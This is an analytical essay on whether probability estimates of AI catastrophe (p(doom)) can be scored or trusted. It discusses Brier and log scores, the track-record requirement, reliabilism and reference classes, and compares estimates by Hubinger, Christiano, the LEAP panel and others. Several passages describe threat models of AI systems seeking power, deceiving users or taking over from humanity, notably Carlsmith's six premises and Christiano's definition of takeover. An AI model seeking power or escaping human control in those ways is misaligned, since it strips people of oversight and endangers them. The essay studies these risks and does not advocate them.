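# What weight should unresolvable probability estimates of AI catastrophe receive?

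## What makes an estimate of AI catastrophe impossible to score?

Many of the people who build artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone, and some of them estimate the probability. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), for "probability of doom", and until recently these estimates circulated mostly among insiders. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and publicly warned that the technology could kill everybody by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed Coxon that evening. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote, adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI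 could kill all humans* (2026) carried both posts the next day.

Part of the argument that followed was about motive. Anthropic was weeks away from going public, and according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from inside the company more shocking than the resignation. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons.

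Axios wrote that nobody could validate or appraise warnings of AI catastrophe, but that it would be reckless not to take them seriously. Scribner (2026) wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks. Hinton puts the chance at 10% to 20%, but says that anybody who offers such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

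The complaint is partly right, but it runs together several difficulties that have different consequences. Telling them apart takes a few terms from forecasting.

### How forecasters score a probability

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Hubinger's credence that AI will have killed all humans by September 2036 is above 10%. A forecasting question resolves when people learn the outcome and can score the forecasts.

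Whether a question resolves, and which way, depends heavily on its wording. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension did not count because the models had already been released and the question asked only about initial release.

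Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if it rains on about ten out of a hundred days given a 10% chance of rain. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones, for example by saying "30%" every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

Scoring rules also reward forecasters for separating the days when rain is more likely from the days when it is less likely. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. The forecaster who always says 30% averages a Brier score of 0.21. A rival who correctly gives two-thirds of the same days a 10%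 chance of rain and the rest a 70% chance is equally well calibrated but averages 0.13.

For a single event, the penalties on a 10% forecast and a 1% forecast are these:

| Forecast | Brier, if it does not happen | Log, if it does not happen | Brier, if it happens | Log, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.9801 | 4.605 |

Forecasters use these two rules because each gives the lowest expected penalty to someone who reports their true credence. Under the Brier score, someone whose credence is *q* and who reports *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so reporting any other number raises the expected penalty.

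That guarantee holds on average, over both possible outcomes. On any one occasion, the less accurate forecaster may well score better. If the true chance of a disaster is 10%, then nine times out of ten a person who said 1% will score better than a person who said 10%.

### Four obstacles

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for testing experts' predictions, dealt with vague forecasts by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast that all humans will die.

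If people can score extinction forecasts only in worlds where extinction did not happen, every recorded Brier penalty is *p*², and forecasting 0% gives the lowest possible penalty, zero. The guarantee described in the previous paragraphs depended on both outcomes entering the average. Without one of them, the rule rewards confident reassurance whatever the real danger, and ranking forecasters by score would only show who gave the lowest estimates.

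Many of the forecasts also have distant dates, often 2050 or 2100, so any score would come too late to help people decide what to do about AI now. This problem is unrelated to extinction, and a forecast of sea level in 2100 has it too. Some estimates of AI risk avoid it because their dates are only one to three years away.

Loose definitions are the most avoidable obstacle and perhaps the most common. People who give a p(doom) may have quite different events in mind:

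- *Extinction* is the death of all humans, or nearly all. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in forecasting such risks, set the line at fewer than 5,000 people alive.
- An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People might survive it in large numbers.
- A *global catastrophe*, in the surveys that matter here, kills more than about 10% of the people alive, which at present would be over 800 million. Humanity could recover from it.

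*AI Risks* (2026), from the Clark Center Forum, a University of Chicago economics site, defines p(doom) as the chance of an extinction-level event. Scribner notes that some people use the term to mean extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

An estimate's meaning can change when others repeat it. Axios quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the 25% as his estimate of the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. If by 2050 AI had helped to install a lasting tyranny over most of the world but killed comparatively few people, the predicted event would have happened under Axios's wording but not under the institute's.

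Careful drafting removes most, but not all, of this trouble. The definition of existential catastrophe includes the word "permanent", which no deadline can test, because an observer can only see that humanity has not regained control *so far*. In a follow-up project, the organisers of the 2022 tournament wanted to include an unrecoverable dystopia but could not find satisfactory criteria for one. Besides extinction, they kept an "unrecoverable collapse", defined as a human population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. That definition is exact, but the period is too long for any judge to apply it.

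The last obstacle is that the event happens at most once. Calibration can only be measured across a group of forecasts. A weather forecaster builds up such a group by making a new forecast each day, but nobody can collect a hundred civilisations to which Hubinger gave a 10% chance of catastrophe and count how many died out. This would be true even if the date were next month, the definition were perfect and people survived to score the estimate.

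### What a single outcome can show

Many of these estimates still resolve, so "impossible to score" is too strong a description of the whole field. A forecast of whether AI will kill all humans by 8 September 2036 can resolve only as no, because nobody would be left to confirm a yes. A dated forecast of a global catastrophe can resolve either way, since most people would survive an event that only just met the definition. Smaller harms are even easier to observe, which Harford sees as an advantage of AIRO, a dashboard on which AI models forecast losses of many sizes.

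Survival is the likely outcome whether the right probability of catastrophe is 10% or 1%, so observing it would do little to show which forecaster was right. Survival has a probability of 0.90 under the first estimate and 0.99 under the second. Observing it therefore multiplies the odds that the 10% forecaster is right, relative to the 1% forecaster, by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. An observer who began with even odds would then give the 10% forecaster just under a 48% chance of being right. The log scores in the table above carry the same information, since the gap between 0.105 and 0.010 is the natural logarithm of 0.99/0.90.

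Checking every year provides no more evidence than checking once a decade. If the risk is steady, 10% per decade is about 1.05% per year and 1% per decade is about 0.1% per year, so each safe year multiplies the odds of the higher estimate against the lower by roughly 0.99. Over ten safe years, this gives the same 0.91 that a single check after a decade would give. Each safe year is therefore only weak evidence that the pessimists are wrong.

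A real forecast comes close to these numbers. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Two months later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him about the risk of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity. Christiano answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". The date is near and both numbers are explicit, but if November 2027 arrives without a takeover, we should still only multiply the odds of 10% against 1% by 0.91, a change too small to settle any argument.

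A takeover or a catastrophe with survivors would be much stronger evidence. It would multiply the odds in favour of the 10% forecaster by ten, raising an observer's confidence in that forecaster from 50% to 91%.

Survival counts heavily against very high estimates. Scribner reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put p(doom) at 99.99%. If Yampolskiy attached a date to that figure and people lived past it, the odds favoring his estimate over a 1% estimate would fall by a factor of almost ten thousand. For an estimate near 50%, they would fall by about half. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) attributes such an estimate to Christiano, on the condition that AI companies take no proactive steps. If the companies take those steps, the forecast no longer applies, and survival to 2029 is no evidence about it.

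### Which estimates are about the same thing

The table below compares some recent estimates with an older one. The LEAP figures are medians among the AI experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth survey of the panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

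| Source and date | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, unconditional, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related global catastrophe: over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
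| Hubinger, 8 September 2026 (Axios) | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Christiano, lecture, 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk", no number |
| Christiano, podcast, 16 November 2026 (Patel) | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | AI-caused global catastrophe: over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.35% / 5% / 12% |

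The three LEAP rows give the same panel's estimates for the same event. The experts' median is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. At most one of these two scenarios will happen, so the estimates for at least one of them will never be scored.

The 2022 row and LEAP cover the same event and dates, but their estimates come from different experts. The estimate for 2050 is 5% in the 2022 row and 2% in LEAP. This is weak evidence that experts have become less worried, because a different choice of experts could produce the same drop even if nobody changed their mind.

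Christiano's lecture is the hardest row to use. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes its opening, which warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano had written in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Neither phrase gives a probability that a scoring rule could use. One listener may take "high risk" to mean 15% and another 60%, and both can claim afterwards that Christiano was right. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported the lecture together with the later podcast figure, but that figure covers one year instead of three, so it does not show what probability Christiano meant by "high risk".

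No one can rank Christiano's podcast figure against LEAP's either, because they are probabilities of different events. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that people who want to stop them are as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but the definition doesn't require deaths. The LEAP question doesn't cover a takeover that kills no one, but it does cover an AI-related disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the survivors in charge, which isn't a takeover by Christiano's definition.

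Severity thresholds matter as much as the kind of event. LEAP's experts gave a median of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date, their median was 2%. Either event could fairly be called a disaster. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on AI risks. The highest figure for any one category, which Scribner reproduces, was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. Nobody can tell whether that is gloomier than Hinton's 10% to 20%, because harm can be catastrophic without ending humanity.

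Hubinger's and LEAP's estimates cover different events and dates, but they can be compared because AI-caused extinction would also meet LEAP's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Anyone who gives extinction by 2036 more than 10%, as Hubinger does, must give at least as much to an AI-related global catastrophe by 2036, unless they expect people to die too slowly for LEAP's five-year window. LEAP's median for 2036 cannot be higher than its median for 2050, which is 2%, or 5% if progress is rapid. Hubinger's probability of catastrophe by 2036 is therefore at least five times the panel's median, and at least twice its median assuming rapid progress. Although differing definitions explain many of the conflicts between published estimates, they do not explain this gap.

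## Does a probability without a track record deserve any trust?

Someone choosing between two weather forecasters can look up how each has done. Nobody can do that with Hubinger's 10% and the LEAP panel's much lower figure, and several critics conclude that such estimates deserve no trust at all. Behind their conclusion is the track-record requirement, the view that a probability deserves trust only if its source has a calibration record on comparable questions. Trusting a probability here means letting it move one's own credence. As an argument, the requirement runs like this:

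1. A probability deserves trust only if there is good reason to think that its source's probabilities match how often things happen.
2. Only a calibration record on comparable questions can supply that reason.
3. Nobody has a calibration record on questions comparable to whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe.
4. Therefore, no probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe deserves trust.

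The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 3 is hard to dispute if "comparable" means other catastrophes on this scale. Most of the disagreement is about premise 2.

### Three ways to convince a sceptic

The best-known critics don't defend premise 2 as it stands. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, allow that a forecaster without a track record might still convince a sceptic by induction, which means counting similar past cases, or by deduction from a reliable theory. If neither is available, the forecaster could point to a track record of skill. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of the three works for human extinction caused by AI.

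Induction needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often an event happens. A car insurer might use accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car. Different reasonable choices might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more for an event such as Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever done so, and forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI catastrophe, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

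Scientists can sometimes deduce the probability of an event nobody has seen. They have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI. Researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are much shakier than the physics of impacts. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could stay in control of the AI.

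An excellent record of predicting elections would give us no reason to believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, because the two kinds of prediction are too different. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about forecasts of AI extinction. They add that the usual scores barely penalise forecasters who exaggerate very small risks.

They also read the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and found speculation that anyone might offer, with hardly any quantitative models. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 varied widely. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, gave 1% or less.

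That scatter is evidence that the estimates are unreliable, even without an outcome to check them against. The experts' highest estimate is 48 times their lowest. If their shared evidence supports a single probability, at least one of those two estimates must be wrong by a factor of at least about seven, the square root of 48. The Cosmos Institute compares such disagreement to a roomful of cardiologists who read the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. A patient could conclude that some of those cardiologists were unreliable without waiting to see whether the heart failed.

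Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than their title might suggest. They object to using these probabilities in public policy, but not to academics producing them or companies consulting them. Their reasons are political as well as statistical. They think a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that bans someone from releasing an AI model openly owes that person a better reason than a forecaster's hunch. They also call their case empirical and accept that better evidence could in theory change it. A reader could agree with all of this and still let Christiano's 10% estimate influence a choice of career.

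Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid example is enough to refute premise 2. They accept estimates of the probability of an impact that causes extinction, although no forecaster has a calibration record on such impacts. Similarly, if a child who has never forecast anything says that two dice have a 1 in 36 chance of landing double six, we should believe the child, because anyone can check the reasoning. A track record is therefore one kind of evidence that a probability is good, and other kinds can replace it.

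A sceptic can repair the premise by saying that an estimate deserves trust only if it rests on a reference class, a reliable theory *or* a track record. That leaves open how good the reference class or theory must be. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no reference class is ever clearly the correct one, and that AI differs from car insurance in degree and not in kind. If so, trust should increase with the quality of the support, and even a poorly supported estimate should get a little. They can fairly answer that a little trust isn't enough to justify government coercion, but that doesn't show that a private person should ignore the estimate.

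### Can the world correct the number?

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) goes further, arguing that a probability is useful only if evidence from the world can correct it. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 in every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown his mistake. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had said that COVID killed 10% of the people it infected, when the right figure was nearer 1%, hospital data would soon have shown the error.

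AI researchers also have data, such as laboratory results on when an AI system deceives its users. But the institute argues that no tested model connects those results to a probability of extinction. Someone can replace one imagined route to disaster with another and raise the estimate from 5% to 7.5% without contradicting any observation.

The institute asks what outcome would show that a 30% chance of doom was wrong. If AI goes well, the forecaster can say that this was the other 70%. The same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, as the institute partly recognises. It answers that a superforecaster who gives a ceasefire a 17% chance also gives 17% to hundreds of other events, and about 17% of them happen. Each forecast is credible because of how the others turned out, but there are no similar forecasts by which to judge an estimate of AI extinction.

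This difference is real, but the institute overstates it when it concludes that such a claim tells us nothing about the world. As the arithmetic of survival showed, a dated estimate loses credibility relative to a lower one each time the date passes safely. This correction is weak, and it only pushes estimates down. A catastrophe would be evidence for the higher estimate, but it might leave nobody alive to revise the lower one.

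Other critics care more about what a number leads people to believe. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and complains that a famous expert's estimate rests on reputation, so the public has to trust the source rather than the method. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists could compare earlier outbreaks and understood the biological mechanisms well, but nobody has anything similar for AI extinction. Gold would like insiders to explain how things could go wrong without giving a percentage.

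This advice is appealing because a percentage is easy to repeat, and the reasoning behind it and even its date can get lost in the repetition. For example, Shendruk quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" correctly, then gives the deadline as 2030.

Shendruk also dismisses averages, arguing that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. This is true if the estimates contain no information. But if each contains a little, and the forecasters don't all make the same mistakes, averaging will cancel some of the error. So the objection depends on first showing that the individual estimates are worthless.

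Harford raises a doubt that would remain even if the estimates were accurate. He retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfect, but they had not thought about what form the computers would take, which turned out to include laptops and games consoles. A government that knew the right p(doom) would have a similar problem, because it could not tell from the number alone whether to worry about a stolen model, a pathogen or an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

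### What makes a credence justified?

Philosophers have worked on the more general problem of what makes a credence good. Unlike a belief, a credence of 10% is neither true nor false, whether or not the event happens.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered calibration as an answer. *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (Tang, 2016) explains that other philosophers have combined this idea with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Looking carefully at the street is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. On the combined view, a credence is justified if it comes from a calibrated process.

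The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who follows the rules of probability, and learns each result before making the next forecast, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Two such forecasters can disagree on every forecast and both have this certainty, so a forecaster's confidence in their own calibration can't replace a record of actual outcomes.

Calibration can favor worse credences over better ones, which weakens the case for requiring a track record, even though the points above seem to support it. Pettigrew, in *What is justified credence?* (2018), points out that anyone can be perfectly calibrated by giving 50% to every claim and 50% to its negation, since exactly half of those will be true. Someone who gives 99% to a single truth and 1% to its negation is not perfectly calibrated, but plainly has better credences.

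Tang adds that a calibrated forecaster can ignore evidence. Someone who gives the city's average chance of rain every morning stays well calibrated, but their credence is not justified on a day when there is strong evidence of a storm.

Tang also considers a forecaster who makes one prediction and then dies. Had this person lived, they would have made the same forecasts as a colleague who proved to be well calibrated. It would be odd to call the colleague's first prediction justified and the dead forecaster's identical prediction unjustified, since both used the same method and the colleague's later record could not have improved a forecast already made.

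More developed versions of reliabilism therefore look beyond the actual record. Jeff Dunn's version, as Pettigrew sets it out, considers every credence a process would produce in the real world and in situations that could easily have arisen. The process is calibrated if, across all those cases, the claims given 60% are true about 60% of the time. In Tang's version, which starts from the evidence, a credence of *x* in a claim is justified if it rests on some ground, and the objective probability of the claim, given that the person has that ground, is about *x*. Tang requires this to remain true given the person's fuller evidence. Pettigrew shows that, with some repairs, the two theories count the same credences as justified.

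Neither theory requires a credence to have a track record. If people who had Hubinger's evidence would face an AI catastrophe in about a tenth of nearby possible worlds, then his 10% could be justified today, but nobody can inspect those worlds. In Pettigrew's example, Aafira and Halim are both 90% confident of sunshine tomorrow. Aafira has noticed that about nine in ten days like today precede a sunny day, while Halim just likes the sun. Only Aafira's credence is justified, but an outsider who hears only "90%" from each cannot tell which one is.

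Premise 2 confuses what makes a credence good with how other people could find out that it is good. A credence can be good without a track record, so the premise is false as a claim about what makes one good. But it contains a good deal of truth about what outsiders can find out, because a track record is their main evidence when they can't examine the reasoning. The case for demanding a track record is therefore strongest when a famous person gives a number without any reasoning.

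### A problem for every probability

Reliabilists also have to say which process produced a credence. Hubinger's 10% came from "forecasting by an AI safety researcher", "predicting disasters from new technology" and "judging a danger after years of working on it", and all three may have very different success rates. Philosophers call the same problem the reference class problem when it arises in assigning probabilities to events.

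Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, describes the reference class problem: people can classify an event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. A smoker who runs marathons has one chance of reaching 80 as a smoker and another as a runner. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who hold that a probability is a frequency. Hájek argues that versions of the other main interpretations face it too, including the classical view, which divides probability equally among the possible outcomes, and the subjectivist view, which treats probability as a degree of belief.

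Drawing on Hájek, the Cosmos Institute argues that AI researchers need a reference class even when they are only reporting their own degree of belief. To arrive at that belief, a researcher still has to decide whether extinction by AI is a case of technology going wrong, of catastrophe for a species or of an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and the institute sees no principled way to choose among them.

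Critics choose reference classes as well. Shendruk remarks that religions have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. Grouping Hubinger's warning with those prophecies puts its chance of coming true close to zero. The chance is a good deal higher if the warning belongs with engineers' warnings about dangers in products they helped build, though few of those were about extinction. Shendruk's comparison is an induction and needs as much defence as the researchers' comparisons do.

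Hájek's argument also applies too broadly for the institute's purpose. If the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, it affects life insurance and rain forecasts, which the institute accepts, so it can't separate good probabilities from worthless ones. The useful difference is how much the answer changes between reasonable classes. For Narayanan and Kapoor's drivers, it changes by perhaps a fifth. For AI, it can change by a factor of a hundred or more, which is a good reason to distrust any exact figure, but a hundredfold range still excludes most of what people might have believed.

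### What a number adds to a guess

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has defended such probabilities for years, thinks the critics misunderstand what a number is for. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) gives the example of experts who study whether people can land on Mars by 2050 and conclude that it is "very unlikely". Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, but to quite different degrees. The experts could invent more phrases to separate these cases, or they could say that the chance of a Mars landing is 5%. Space agencies might well act differently at 5% than at 25%, though "unlikely" covers both.

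Alexander uses three cases to answer the complaint that giving a probability implies knowledge the forecaster lacks. They are a fair coin, a coin known to be biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into two groups labelled "heads" and "tails". Most people would give heads 50% in every case, although they know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. A probability describes the balance between outcomes but doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so readers have to ask about the evidence separately.

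Gold and Alexander can both be right. Alexander describes what probabilities mean to people who use them often, and Gold describes what a newspaper reader is likely to hear when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%". The remedy is to state the evidence next to the number. Replacing the number with "a serious risk" would be vaguer and would hide the lack of evidence just as well.

Alexander's most ambitious argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an outstanding record. Suppose they give a US president a 17% chance of impeachment. There is no set of identical presidencies to sample from. But about 17% of the events to which Samotsvety give a 17% chance do happen, and an oil trader who used their numbers would do better over time than one who picked numbers at random. If someone objects on philosophical grounds to calling such a number a probability, Alexander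 is willing to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way, and he gives 20% as his own for AI destroying all humans before 2100.

The first half of this argument shows that an event doesn't have to repeat for a probability of it to be useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree. The step to AI is much weaker. Samotsvety's 17% stands out because of their record on similar questions. Alexander's 20% has no such record behind it, so calling both numbers probabilities doesn't make them equally credible. The Cosmos Institute makes a related complaint, that people call these figures rough heuristics when challenged and then use them in cost-benefit calculations.

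Alexander replies to the worry that AI is too poorly understood to assign probabilities by saying that complete ignorance would justify 50%. That figure depends on how the possibilities are divided, which is the reference class problem again, in its classical form. If the outcomes are existential catastrophe or none, giving each the same probability makes catastrophe 50% likely. If they are extinction, survival under permanent AI control, and neither, the same rule makes existential catastrophe two-thirds likely, because the first two outcomes both count.

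But Alexander doesn't rely much on the 50%. He argues that people who find it absurd must know something relevant. They know that most technologies do not destroy the world, that the world has lasted a very long time, and that AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts is. Weighing those facts leads to some degree of belief, and he thinks it is better to state it.

### Trusting a person or an argument

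Alexander compares citing the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. From either statement, a listener learns that well-informed people have found some arguments convincing and where to look for them, though neither statement is itself an argument. The comparison makes p(doom) seem better supported than it is, since climatologists largely agree with one another and have tested their models against decades of temperatures. Still, it suggests that readers can address Shendruk's complaint about trusting the source and not the method by reading the arguments themselves.

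In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this easier by splitting the risk into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave a credence to each premise, assuming that the ones before it are true.

| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand strategy and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
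| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

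Multiplying the six gives about 5%. A year later Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10%.

A reader can use this table without trusting Carlsmith. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has made the first two premises nearly certain can set both to 100%, which raises the product to about 10%. Someone who thinks companies would recall dangerous systems after an early disaster can lower the probability of premise 5. Two people whose totals differ can find out which premise they disagree on, which they couldn't do with only a p(doom) figure from each.

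Events can also correct parts of the estimate. People would survive to see whether premise 4 came true. If the first four premises all came true, Carlsmith's 2021 credences would imply a 38% chance of catastrophe. If by 2070 nobody could build the AI systems Carlsmith describes, this danger would not arise by then. The Cosmos Institute is right that no tested model links today's experiments to extinction, but Carlsmith's premises break the link into steps, several of which can be checked against evidence.

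Premise 5 is different because nobody has seen AI systems try to take power from all of humanity, so the 40% is the kind of judgement the critics distrust. Carlsmith openly acknowledges that his numbers are uncertain. His total ranged from about 1% with optimistic credences to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. He also warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the total. However, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product is a lower bound.

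Carlsmith makes only the modest claim that the exercise improves on "brute agnosticism", which seems about right. The table gives little reason to believe 5% rather than 10%, but it does give a reason to take the danger seriously without relying on anybody's reputation. A reader who finds the reasons for each step weak can discount the total accordingly.

### Rejecting a number without rejecting comparisons

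Many critics who refuse to give a number still compare likelihoods. Gold writes that AI obviously poses serious risks and that warning people about them is reasonable. The Cosmos Institute says the danger deserves attention. Neither would say this about a danger as remote as an alien invasion, so both must think an AI disaster is more likely, or at least that there is a better case for expecting one.

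Such comparisons imply rough numbers. Suppose someone will not state a p(doom), but agrees that catastrophe is less likely than three heads in a row from a fair coin (12.5%) and more likely than ten in a row (about 0.1%). This person has placed the risk between those two figures. Giving a range may be a wise way to avoid false precision, but it is still a probability estimate.

Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor comment that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their own threshold for the label near 0.015%. They don't claim that 0.015% is the true risk, but their comment only makes sense if probabilities of this unprecedented event can be too high or too low, and if a person with no track record can sometimes tell when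 they are.

A critic could be more consistent and refuse all comparisons, but would then have no grounds for saying that Yampolskiy's 99.99% is too high, or that a catastrophe this year is less likely than rain this week. Hardly anyone is that agnostic, and being so wouldn't help anyone decide what to worry about. The critics have a much stronger case against the second digit of a p(doom) estimate than against the claim that the risk is above one in a million.

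### Confident low estimates

If the track-record requirement were sound, it would also rule out trusting low estimates, because none of the four steps depends on the probability being high. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and they have no track record on extinctions either. The Cosmos Institute applies its standard evenly, calling the investor Marc Andreessen's reported p(doom) of 0% a logical impossibility. Certainty about the future isn't strictly illogical, but it needs extraordinary evidence, and under the log score a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens.

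Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately list only reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, leaving aside reasons why they might underestimate it. They argue that people are using high estimates to justify restrictions on freedom, and that whoever wants the restrictions must justify the numbers. This is a defensible rule about who has to persuade whom in a democracy, but it provides no evidence that the risk is small, even if nobody can justify the high estimates.

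They don't always keep to the rule, either. They write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, but nobody has a track record of predicting such an unprecedented event. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. They promised to argue the point in a later essay, as they should, because only an argument could support it.

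Their opening example raises the same difficulty. They ask whether readers would take them seriously if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, and answer that readers would not. But if they had predicted a one-in-a-billion chance, few people would have demanded their calibration record. We reject the 80% because we are already confident that the true figure is tiny. We have no record of forecasting alien landings, but we have reasons for that confidence, chiefly that aliens have never landed and nothing suggests that the next ten years will be different.

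Low estimates of AI catastrophe need a similar defence. No year so far has brought such a catastrophe, but companies in earlier years did not have AI systems as capable as today's, or plans to build ones that surpass people at everything. The two sides therefore disagree about whether anything suggests that the next ten years will be different.

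## How many resolved forecasts would it take to judge someone on rare events?

If an event never happens in *n* independent cases, the statistical rule of three gives about 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on its probability in each case. This is because an event with probability *p* in each case has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of never happening, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

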